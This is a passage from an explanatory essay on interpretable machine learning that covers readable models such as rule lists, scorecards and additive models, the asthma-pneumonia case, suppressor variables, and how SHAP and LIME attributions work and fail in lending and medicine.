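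Familiar measurements can also become harder to interpret once researchers summarize them. Zytek and colleagues worked with six experienced clinicians on predicting complications after heart surgery, and found that some summaries were less interpretable than the original signals. This matters for the intensive-care model, which reduces 24 hours of each vital sign to six numbers. A heart rate that rises steadily from 80 to 120 has the same average, minimum and maximum as one that falls steadily from 120 to 80, but a doctor would draw very different conclusions from the two charts. Unless one of the six numbers records the direction of change, the model cannot distinguish these patients by heart rate, even though "average heart rate" sounds clear.

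### What named inputs make possible

The child welfare expert could object to the missing dates of birth only because the input had a readable name. Nobody could have raised that objection if the input had been called "x12", which Zytek and colleagues give as an example of a feature that may predict well but that users cannot read. Named inputs that refer to familiar quantities in the field make several useful checks possible.

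Specialists can look for errors in the data. A nurse will recognize that a resting heart rate of 400 is a mistake, and a loan officer will question a negative income. Some values are estimates that software has used to fill gaps. Zytek and colleagues found that charts of satellite data confused users when the charts did not mark these estimates, and the satellite operators they worked with asked for a way to tell which values were real.

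Specialists can also look for leaks, which are inputs containing information that would not be available when the model makes its prediction. A model that predicts default from the fees charged by a debt collector would look excellent in testing but be useless for new applicants. Less obvious leaks take knowledge of the field to spot. The fuller flood models that Ford and colleagues built include the runoff ratio, the share of rainfall that ends up in the river. A hydrologist will recognize from the name that this figure comes from the river's own flow record, so nobody can calculate it directly for a river without a gauge. If the record runs into the test years, the ratio also gives the model some information about the floods it is supposed to estimate, though the effect is probably small because a long-term average depends little on a few floods.

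Forbidden inputs, such as an applicant's race in a lending model, are also easier to find when the inputs have names. The health-cost algorithm shows the limit of this check, because it left out race and still produced a large racial disparity.

The most valuable benefit is that specialists can write behavioural tests, in which they change the inputs in a controlled way and specify how the output must respond. A hydrologist might require the two rainfall models to predict less flow when the same storm falls on drier soil, and more flow when more rain falls on equally wet soil.

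| Storm | Rainfall | Soil wetness | Model A | Model B | Even blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the record | 50 mm | 0.5 | 30 mm | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| Same rain, drier soil | 50 mm | 0.1 | 30 mm | 6 mm | 18 mm |
| Double the rain, same wetness | 100 mm | 0.5 | 60 mm | 30 mm | 45 mm |

Model A fails the first test because it does not account for the soil, and model B fails the second because it does not account for the rain. Every blend that gives some weight to each model passes both tests, including the even blend, but the blends' predictions for the storm on dry soil range from just above 6 mm to just below 30 mm. The tests rule out two models that could not be distinguished by their past accuracy, but they do not determine how much water the river will carry.

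Nobody could have written either test if the inputs had been named x1 and x2. But the hydrologist could not tell from the list of inputs which model would fail, and had to run the tests to find out. A paper whose only evidence is that its inputs are familiar can claim that specialists can audit those inputs, but it also needs evidence about how the model combines them before it can claim that specialists understand the model.

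## Interpretable because the model is small enough to read

If a model's whole rule fits on a page, a specialist can read how it combines its inputs, and nobody needs a separate method to explain it.

### Rules, points and curves

The shortest readable models are lists of rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a complete one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm chose these rules from Florida court data. A short decision tree works much the same way, with branches instead of a list.

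A point score gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Lenders call such models scorecards, and doctors use hundreds of them. This one, also from Rudin, estimates the chance of an arrest within three years of leaving prison:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
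| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for age, for a total of 2 and an estimated risk of 73.1%. The same person at 30 would score 1, for an estimated risk of 50%. The percentages follow the logistic formula, with the log-odds equal to the total minus 1, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

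Additive models are more flexible. They draw one curve per input and add up the heights:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability, $\beta_0$ sets the baseline and $f_j$ is the curve for input $x_j$. The model is an ordinary logistic regression if every curve is a straight line, and a scorecard if every curve is a set of steps.

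In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) show how a loan model scores one input. The input summarizes risk from credit-bureau data, and higher values are safer. Every applicant with a recorded value starts at −1.094. The model adds 0.768 if the value is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if it is below 71 and another 0.782 if it is below 64. An applicant at 73 gets −1.094 + 0.768 + 0.595 = 0.269, and one at 33 gets 1.799. Chen and colleagues required the added amounts to be zero or positive, so a better value can never raise the estimated risk.

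Each curve is simple because it ignores the other inputs. An additive model that predicts river flow directly from rain and soil wetness therefore adds the same flow for an extra 10 mm of rain whether the soil is dry or saturated, which is wrong for most rivers. Researchers can fix this by adding terms for pairs of inputs, but each pair adds a heat map that someone has to read.

### Rudin's argument

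Rudin argues that people should use models like these for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. A post-hoc explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary. If the explanation matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and users can't tell which cases those are. A readable model avoids this problem because its calculation serves as the explanation.

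She also makes two practical points about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. First, COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account. A judge who could see the formula would know to weigh that separately, but many judges may not realize it is missing. Second, COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130}$ is about 73%). The three-rule list needs only age, sex and past offences, and it had similar error rates to COMPAS on the Florida data.

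Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must predict less well, at least for tables of meaningful, carefully prepared inputs. She bases this partly on her work predicting electrical failures under New York's streets, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Reading the models led her team to errors in the data, and fixing those errors helped much more than switching algorithms.

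Rudin also offers a theoretical reason, based on equifinality. She calls all the nearly optimal models for a dataset its Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. A good readable model is therefore likely in many cases but not guaranteed, and Rudin concedes that finding one can be computationally very hard. She had never come across a high-stakes task that needed a black box, though this is one researcher's experience.

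### The FICO challenge

A public contest was an early test of the accuracy claim. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US credit score, released about 10,000 anonymized applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 inputs each. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the organizers asked for a black box and an explanation of it. Chen and colleagues, a team that included Rudin, instead submitted an additive model in which ten small scorecards feed a final one, and won a recognition award.

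They compared models by AUC, the same measure on which the intensive-care model scored 80%. Here, AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

| Model | AUC, original inputs | AUC, inputs cut into steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer additive model | – | 0.806 |

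Scores varied by about 0.03 between test samples, so the three figures on the right are close to a tie. Most of the improvement came from preparing the inputs, as Rudin would predict. This preparation helped XGBoost, which is a little odd because XGBoost sets its own cut-offs. Its settings may have let it fit noise, and if so, better tuning might have put it ahead.

An IBM team won first place for the highest score in an empirical evaluation. Its model had just two rules with three conditions each, and was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) says the evaluation tested interpretability with people. Data scientists who knew the field saw the explanations without the predictions and had to work out what the model would predict. But the two rules only output yes or no, so they can't rank applicants within each group, which would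 matter to a lender that sets interest rates by risk. Since about half of these applicants defaulted, 72% accuracy means an AUC of about 0.72, well below 0.806.

The data also suited readable models. The team's original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), notes that each of the 23 inputs was interpretable by itself and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. One input, the credit-bureau summary, is itself a consolidated risk score, so readers can see how the additive model uses it but not how the bureau calculated it.

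### Newer comparisons

Recent credit results are less favourable. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses as its baseline a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which models that combine many smaller ones gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. Tabular foundation models did best on average. These are networks too large for anyone to read, trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, which take in a lender's whole table and predict without further training. Their lead was largest where data were scarce or defaults rare. Defaults were not rare in the FICO data, where about half of the applicants defaulted.

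Foundation models also lead across tables of all kinds. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) rates methods the way chess players are rated, by their wins and losses against each other. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports TabArena rankings in which the top foundation model leads LightGBM, a boosted-tree program like XGBoost, by 400 points, or ten expected wins for every loss. Both are black boxes, so the gap shows how much the best black boxes have improved, not how much worse a readable model would do. The ratings also ignore the size of each win, so a method can lose nearly every time by a margin too small to matter to a bank.

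How much accuracy a readable model loses depends heavily on the dataset. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three of seven datasets and fell more than 0.4 behind on three others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A single decision tree recovered most of that loss on two of those three. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off, though there could still be a loss on average. The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable winner for yes-or-no predictions, so a team that has tried only logistic regression hasn't shown that readable models in general lose accuracy.

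Medical papers often skip this comparison or make it unfairly. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model to Predict Mortality* (2026) reports that XGBoost beat four standard clinical point scores for patients with a complication of sepsis. But XGBoost had the advantage of being fitted to this kind of patient, while doctors designed the scores for general use. A fairer comparison would use a new point score fitted to the same data. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* (2025), the researchers could have read a linear model directly, and it did about as well as XGBoost, but they chose XGBoost, partly because SHAP could then explain it.

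Rudin's claim that readable models *often* lose no accuracy holds up. On credit data, though, the best black boxes have improved since 2018, and a lender can only find out how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model by measuring the difference on its own loans.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case for readable models, which comes from a mid-1990s project to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Neural networks predicted deaths most accurately, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another team member's program, which learned readable rules, produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die.

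Doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. They thought the link between asthma and lower risk was real and arose because asthma patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. A hospital that used the prediction to send low-risk patients home would have withheld the care that had lowered the asthma patients' risk.

The neural networks had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The team knew how to fix that one problem, but had no way to find others like it, so they chose logistic regression and accepted the lower accuracy.

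Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with some pairwise terms to 14,199 of these patients, 11% of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so this time the readable model performed at least as well as the other methods they tried. The asthma effect had its own graph, which an expert could redraw or set to zero. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. An odd-looking heart-rate graph led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently recorded all of these as zero, meaning normal.

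Reading the model revealed the pattern, but doctors had to explain it, and their explanation was an informed guess. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls them saying that asthma patients "probably" went straight into hospital. Later work makes the guess more credible. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death in the pneumonia records, which would lower an average patient's risk of death from about 10.9% to 8.9%. They also examined intensive-care records that include treatments, where the risk of death rises with creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, but falls again at very high levels. Doctors' use of continuous dialysis jumps at 3 and 6 mg/dL, which is consistent with treatment lowering the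 risk but doesn't prove it.

Whether the asthma curve is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) points out in a set of slides that the unedited model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide who gets that care.

### How small is small enough

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look at them all with some patience. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts hospital readmission within 30 days, has 4,456. They call it intelligible too, because usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. It fails Lipton's test, since nobody could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. The paper presents the six largest terms for each of three patients. Those terms are exact, unlike the explanations from most post-hoc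 methods, but a reader could easily miss another error like the asthma one among thousands of graphs.

Even a few graphs can be hard to read. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the pair terms in standard additive models are often so jagged that practitioners can't compare them with what they know, and it restricts each term to a single smooth hump. On six datasets, the restricted models were as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pair terms, so some of the unrestricted models' accuracy seems to come from shapes that people struggle to read.

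### A correct weight on an irrelevant input

Now take the smallest model possible, with two inputs and no error at all. Some river gauges use a pressure sensor on the riverbed. It registers the water above it, $s$, plus the air above the water, $n$. A second sensor on the bank registers only the air:

$$x_1 = s + n \qquad\qquad x_2 = n$$

The hydrologist wants to know $s$. A linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ misses it by

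$$s - w_1(s+n) - w_2n = (1-w_1)\,s - (w_1+w_2)\,n.$$

This is zero for every river level and every air pressure only if $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. The exact model is therefore $x_1 - x_2$. If the air pressure is 1,030 cm of water and the river is 150 cm deep, the sensors read 1,180 and 1,030, and the difference is 150.

Suppose that air pressure is unrelated to the river's level. Someone who reads the model as a description of the river will see two weights of equal size and wrongly conclude that air pressure matters as much as the first reading, and that high pressure lowers the river. The second sensor has no predictive value by itself and scores an NSE of 0. The first scores 0.5 by itself if $s$ and $n$ vary equally. Together they score 1, because the second reading removes the noise from the first.

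Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2014, when neuroscientists were reading the weights of linear models as maps of brain activity. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) builds on their example and shows that an input with no link to the outcome can still get a weight of −1 in a perfect classifier. Many attribution methods also assign importance to such inputs.

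In lending, the mistake could lead to a false accusation. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe et al., 2024) notes that a large weight on a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, may only remove variation related to that attribute from other inputs. If the incomes on one region's loan applications included a housing allowance that had no bearing on repayment, a good model would subtract it by putting a negative weight on the region. An auditor might take that weight as a penalty on the people who live there, when it only corrects the income figure. The auditor would still be right to ask about it, because the same weight could be a real penalty, and the formula alone doesn't show which it is.

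The weight of −1 still correctly describes the mechanism of the model. If the bank sensor drifts upward by 5 cm, the estimated depth will drop by 5 cm, even though the river hasn't changed. To learn about the mechanism of the world, the hydrologist has to know what the sensors measure, and the formula doesn't contain that information.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

Rudin's theoretical argument implies that if the data allow many nearly optimal models, they may also allow many readable ones, which may disagree. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted additive models to the same data with different algorithms and found that equally accurate models could have different or even contradictory curves. Models that used only a few inputs could miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly, so the most readable model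 may be the wrong one to trust.

With the pneumonia data, what a reader learns from the model can depend heavily on the algorithm used to fit it. In the tree-based model, the risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in insurance or activity. When they fitted smooth curves instead, the jumps disappeared, so someone who saw only that model would have had no reason to consider retirement. The smooth model was somewhat less accurate, which is some evidence that the jumps are real, though the researchers weren't sure about the one at 86.

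Rudin sees the variety of models as an opportunity, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. But if experts choose a model because it agrees with them, its agreement is not evidence that they are right. It is safer to fit several readable models and report which curves appear in all of them.

A pattern that appears in several kinds of model is still only evidence about the data. Lengerich and colleagues found that the apparent protective effect of asthma hardly depended on the type of model or the algorithm. The 1990s rule program, logistic regression and the additive model all found it. All three were readable, but a doctor who relied on them would have sent asthma patients home.

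## Interpretable because each input's contribution can be calculated

When a model is too big to read, like the 300 trees that estimate deaths in intensive care, researchers usually rely on SHAP. SHAP's attributions have an exact meaning, but it depends on choices that papers seldom report and is narrower than the usual meaning of "contribution".

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP uses the arithmetic of a rule for sharing a group's earnings, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The rule treats members as joining the group one at a time and credits each with the rise in earnings when they join. That rise can depend on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining.

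In SHAP, the inputs are the members, and the earnings are the gap between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction. The calculation starts with no inputs, when the best guess is the average. It then adds the inputs one by one, records how much the expected prediction moves at each step, and averages over all the orders. For a model with $d$ inputs, the attribution of input $i$ is

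$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of inputs that does not include $i$, $|S|$ is the number of inputs in it, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The attributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

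The sum can have many terms. The 18 inputs to Tiwari's loan model, for example, form 262,144 different sets. For models made of trees, TreeSHAP finds the exact values quickly, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods. For other models, researchers often use Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values from a random sample of altered cases. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) showed that this sampling makes the estimates unstable, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations.

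### Two answers for one rainfall model

The difficult part is $v(S)$, because a model cannot run with an input missing. Something has to go in its place.

In the record where soil wetness $W$ always equals rainfall $R$ divided by 100, suppose rainfall averages 20 mm and wetness averages 0.2. Rainfall model A, $Q = 0.6R$, then predicts 12 mm on average. On a day with 50 mm of rain and a wetness of 0.5, it predicts 30 mm, which is 18 mm above average.

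Interventional SHAP replaces an absent input with values from other days, regardless of which values the remaining inputs have. Conditional SHAP uses values that normally accompany those inputs. If only wetness is known, and it is 0.5, the record implies 50 mm of rain, so conditional SHAP gives an expected flow of 30 mm. Interventional SHAP does not use the link between wetness and rain, and gives 12 mm.

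| Inputs present | Expected flow, interventional | Expected flow, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 mm | 12 mm |
| Rainfall only | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| Wetness only | 12 mm | 30 mm |
| Both | 30 mm | 30 mm |

With two inputs there are two orders, and each counts for half. Interventional SHAP gives

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}(30-12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(30-12) = 18 \qquad \phi_W = \tfrac{1}{2}(12-12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(30-30) = 0$$

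and conditional SHAP gives

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}(30-12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(30-30) = 9 \qquad \phi_W = \tfrac{1}{2}(30-12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(30-30) = 9$$

Conditional SHAP gives wetness half of the credit even though wetness does not appear in the formula. It gives the same 9 and 9 for model B, which uses only wetness, and for the even blend of the two. A reader could not tell from that chart which of the three models produced it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar two-input example to warn that conditional SHAP can mislead when inputs are correlated.

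Interventional SHAP has a different weakness. It runs the model on days that never happened, such as one with 50 mm of rain and a wetness of 0.2. This is harmless for a formula as simple as model A, but a network or a set of trees can give erratic predictions for combinations that were not in its training data.

Papers seldom say which version of SHAP they ran, and only one of the studies Caterson and colleagues reviewed reported any SHAP or LIME settings. Sarpong and Commey conclude that when inputs are correlated, a SHAP value is not fully specified unless the version is reported with it.

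### Which version answers which question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional SHAP is for people who want to understand the model, and conditional SHAP is for people who want to understand patterns in the data. They fitted a linear model to health-survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit, because it correlates with the inputs the model did use. This would be wrong as a description of the model's formula, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a lending model's permitted inputs are standing in for a forbidden one.

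They then tested both versions on a logistic regression trained on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by attribution and, in that order, set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the interventional attribution of an input in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average, and setting the input to its average moves the log-odds by exactly that amount.

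Conditional SHAP did better in Chen and colleagues' other experiment. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 near the top, because the fitted model had often picked one gene from a correlated group and ignored the rest. So conditional SHAP can help a biologist choose which genes to test next, but the biologist would still need the experiment to find out which of several correlated genes affects the response.

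### The comparison, the units and the average

An attribution is always relative to some set of reference cases. For the same model and the same storm, rainfall contributes 18 mm when compared with the average day, but $0.6 \times (50-40) = 6$ mm when compared with wet days that average 40 mm.

In medical data, one outcome is often much rarer than the other. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) found that this imbalance left points far from the general trend in SHAP charts, and that balancing the two outcomes in the data reduced them. But balancing also changes what each patient is compared with, from a typical patient to a mixture in which the rare outcome is common. The tidier chart may be easier to read without showing more accurately what the model does for the hospital's patients.

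SHAP values for yes-or-no outcomes are also easy to misread because they are often in log-odds, not percentage points. An attribution of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises a 10% risk to about 18% and a 50% risk to about 67%. Equal bars on two patients' charts can therefore mean quite different changes in risk.

Many papers average the absolute values of each input's attributions over the whole dataset and show the results in one bar chart. Suppose one input adds 0.1 to the estimate for each of 100 patients, while another adds 5 for a single patient and nothing for the rest. The second input averages only 0.05, so it ranks below the first, although it decides the prediction for one patient.

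### LIME and disagreement between methods

LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the black box on each, and fits its linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The researcher has to choose how to alter the copies and how close a copy must be to count.

For model A, a basic version of LIME gives rainfall a weight of 0.6 every day, because the prediction rises by 0.6 mm for each extra millimetre of rain. Interventional SHAP gives rainfall a contribution of 18 mm on the day with 50 mm of rain and 0 on a day with the average 20 mm. Both are right about model A, because LIME estimates the slope, while SHAP divides the difference between a day's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs.

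Disagreements like this are common. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean that the explanations ranked the inputs in the same order. Researchers therefore can't treat the methods as interchangeable, and an author who tries several can choose the most convenient chart. However, methods can disagree without any of them miscalculating. Sarpong and Commey recommend treating a difference as a real disagreement only if it remains after checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same reference cases and treat absent inputs alike.

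### Explanations that hide the model

Slack and colleagues showed that someone who controls a model can make it discriminate while LIME and Kernel SHAP produce explanations that hide the discrimination. According to Sarpong and Commey, both methods run the model on artificial cases, and the trick exploits those cases.

A lender's model could first check whether an application looks real. If it does, the model rejects women. If it looks like an unnatural mixture of several people's data, the model decides by income. Most of the cases LIME generates are such mixtures, so income would appear to be the deciding factor in its explanation, even though the model rejects every real female applicant because of her sex.

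The result shows that an auditor cannot rely on a clean attribution chart to rule out discrimination by a lender that has a motive to cheat. It has little bearing on honest models, which have no such switch. An auditor can defend against the trick by running the model only on realistic applications, or by skipping the explanation and checking whether the model's decisions change when the recorded sex on real applications is changed.

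### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues published a more general result in PNAS in 2024. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarizes it as a proof that common attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. The theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and whose attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each.

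A model with one input shows why this can happen. Suppose it predicts 30 mm of flow for 50 mm of rain, and 12 mm on average. Rainfall is the only input, so its attribution is the full 18 mm difference. Suppose also that the prediction would rise with one more millimetre of rain. A different model could have the same average and the same prediction at 50 mm of rain, but reach its peak there and fall afterwards. Rainfall's attribution is 18 mm in both models, so it doesn't show whether more rain would raise or lower the prediction.

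The theorem shows that, for flexible models, a person cannot infer from SHAP values alone how the prediction would respond to a change. They can find out by running the model with 51 mm of rain. The theorem describes a worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is usually as bad as guessing, and for model A SHAP happens to give the right direction.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a limit on rankings. When inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models may rank them in opposite orders, as models A and B do with rainfall and wetness. No ranking can then be faithful to each model and also stay the same across them, unless it declares the inputs tied. The theorem applies to every method that ranks the inputs of a single model, so a better version of SHAP would have the same limit.

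The criticism in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is weaker. The paper tests explanation methods by adding an input that correlates with a model's output but played no part in its training, and reports that SHAP and LIME are prone to attributing the output to such inputs. The test is reasonable, but the paper's overall score also penalizes an explanation when its attributions move together with the model's output. In model A, an extra millimetre of rain raises both the prediction and rainfall's interventional SHAP value by 0.6, so a correct attribution would get the worst possible mark on that part of the score.

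### Explanation tools on lending models

None of these results shows how well the tools work on ordinary credit data. The most thorough test comes from FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre, and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained several models on real credit-bureau records. They selected 3,000 applicants whose default risk an XGBoost model put above 10%, and treated them as rejected. They then used nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, to identify the four inputs that did most to cause each rejection. Lenders typically give rejected applicants about four reasons.

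Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers checked the answers in two indirect ways. First, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four inputs and checked whether the model rejected that person too, as it should if those inputs drove the original rejection. Second, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and counted how many applicants moved below the 10% threshold. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

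| How the tool chose four inputs | Complex models: lookalikes accepted | Complex models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: lookalikes accepted | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

SHAP did far better than chance on the complex models, XGBoost and a neural network with hundreds of inputs, while LIME did barely better than chance. LIME did well on logistic regression, perhaps because LIME itself fits a linear model.

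How a company used SHAP also mattered. Two of the SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their attribution and ignored the sign, so they could list something that had counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for rejection. For one of these tools, the complex models accepted 24% of the lookalikes. A bank that says only that it "uses SHAP" hasn't disclosed whether its tool accounts for the sign, which makes the difference between a good tool and a mediocre one.

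Even among the good tools, any two that used the largest positive SHAP values shared, on average, only 1.8 of the four inputs on complex models and 2.4 on logistic regression. Some of this disagreement is trivial, since one tool may list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. When Blattner and colleagues grouped the inputs by the kind of credit information they contain, agreement on the complex models rose to about 2.3.

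The 13% in the table is low because four inputs out of hundreds rarely account for a whole rejection. The researchers also asked companies to propose realistic changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For XGBoost, the companies proposed an average of 62 changes per person, and only 36% of applicants would have been approved after making them. So a tool can be good at identifying what counted against applicants but of little use in advising them what to do next.

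The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some input names, and the models were less refined than the ones lenders use. The comparison with random inputs is still convincing because it used the same models and applicants throughout.

### Whether explanations survive retraining

Lenders and hospitals retrain their models from time to time. If retraining changes the explanations but not the accuracy, an applicant's official reasons for rejection may depend on chance.

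Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on the records of 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan, 22% of which defaulted. The models had the same settings and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their AUCs were almost identical, between 0.774 and 0.781. In the SHAP rankings, the credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. In the middle of the rankings, one indicator of repayment status held 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st.

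Overall agreement between the 100 rankings was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, because the input that ranked last every time marks accounts that were eight months behind in April, and only two of the 30,000 were. The rankings are also averages over many accounts, so they don't show whether a given customer would get the same reasons each time. Lin and Wang kept the share of defaults at 22%, so their study can't show whether explanations become less stable when defaults are rarer. Caraker and colleagues report that class imbalance does increase instability, but in artificial data.

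To test the reasons given to individual applicants, Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. They trained 25 models, and for 43% of rejected applicants, the top reason depended on which model explained the decision. This is close to a worst case, since the inputs are so similar that an applicant who hears "salary" instead of "bonus" has learned much the same thing. In another simulation, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped ranks only 8% of the time, although Caraker and colleagues suggest in their introduction that in lending the two could swap about half the time. On 32,581 real Lending Club loans, no pair of correlated inputs had an unstable ranking, because one input in each pair clearly mattered more. Rankings flip when inputs are both strongly correlated and about equally important.

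In the same paper, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a standard breast cancer dataset, which contains 30 measurements of cell nuclei from tumour samples. Two of these, the largest perimeter and the largest area, are almost the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.98. Their order reversed in 48% of comparisons between models. Of the 435 possible pairs of measurements, 162 reversed more than 10% of the time. Part of this was an artefact of explaining each model on different patients. Using the same patients for every model reduced the number to 102.

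A paper that tells doctors that perimeter matters more than area is therefore reporting a nearly random ranking. It could safely report that the size of the nuclei matters.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of many models, and suggest that 25 are usually enough. But with 25 models, the order of perimeter and area still reversed 30% of the time. It could not reverse with 50, because there were only 50 models and so only one possible average. Averaging also changes what the explanation describes, which is a problem for a hospital that uses one model and needs an explanation of that model. For example, the average of models A and B gives rainfall and wetness 9 mm each, which is a fair summary of what the record supports but false of model A.

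A method's rankings can be stable without reflecting how much each input contributed. For example, a method that always put the inputs in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP produced more stable rankings than the other methods it tested, on data that included customer turnover, diabetes and heart disease. That is a good reason to prefer SHAP if the methods are otherwise equal.

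### What attributions are good for

Despite these criticisms, SHAP values have a defined meaning. If a paper states the reference cases and the output being explained, interventional SHAP splits the gap between any prediction and the average prediction exactly across the inputs. Most of the criticisms apply to people who use the values to answer a different question.

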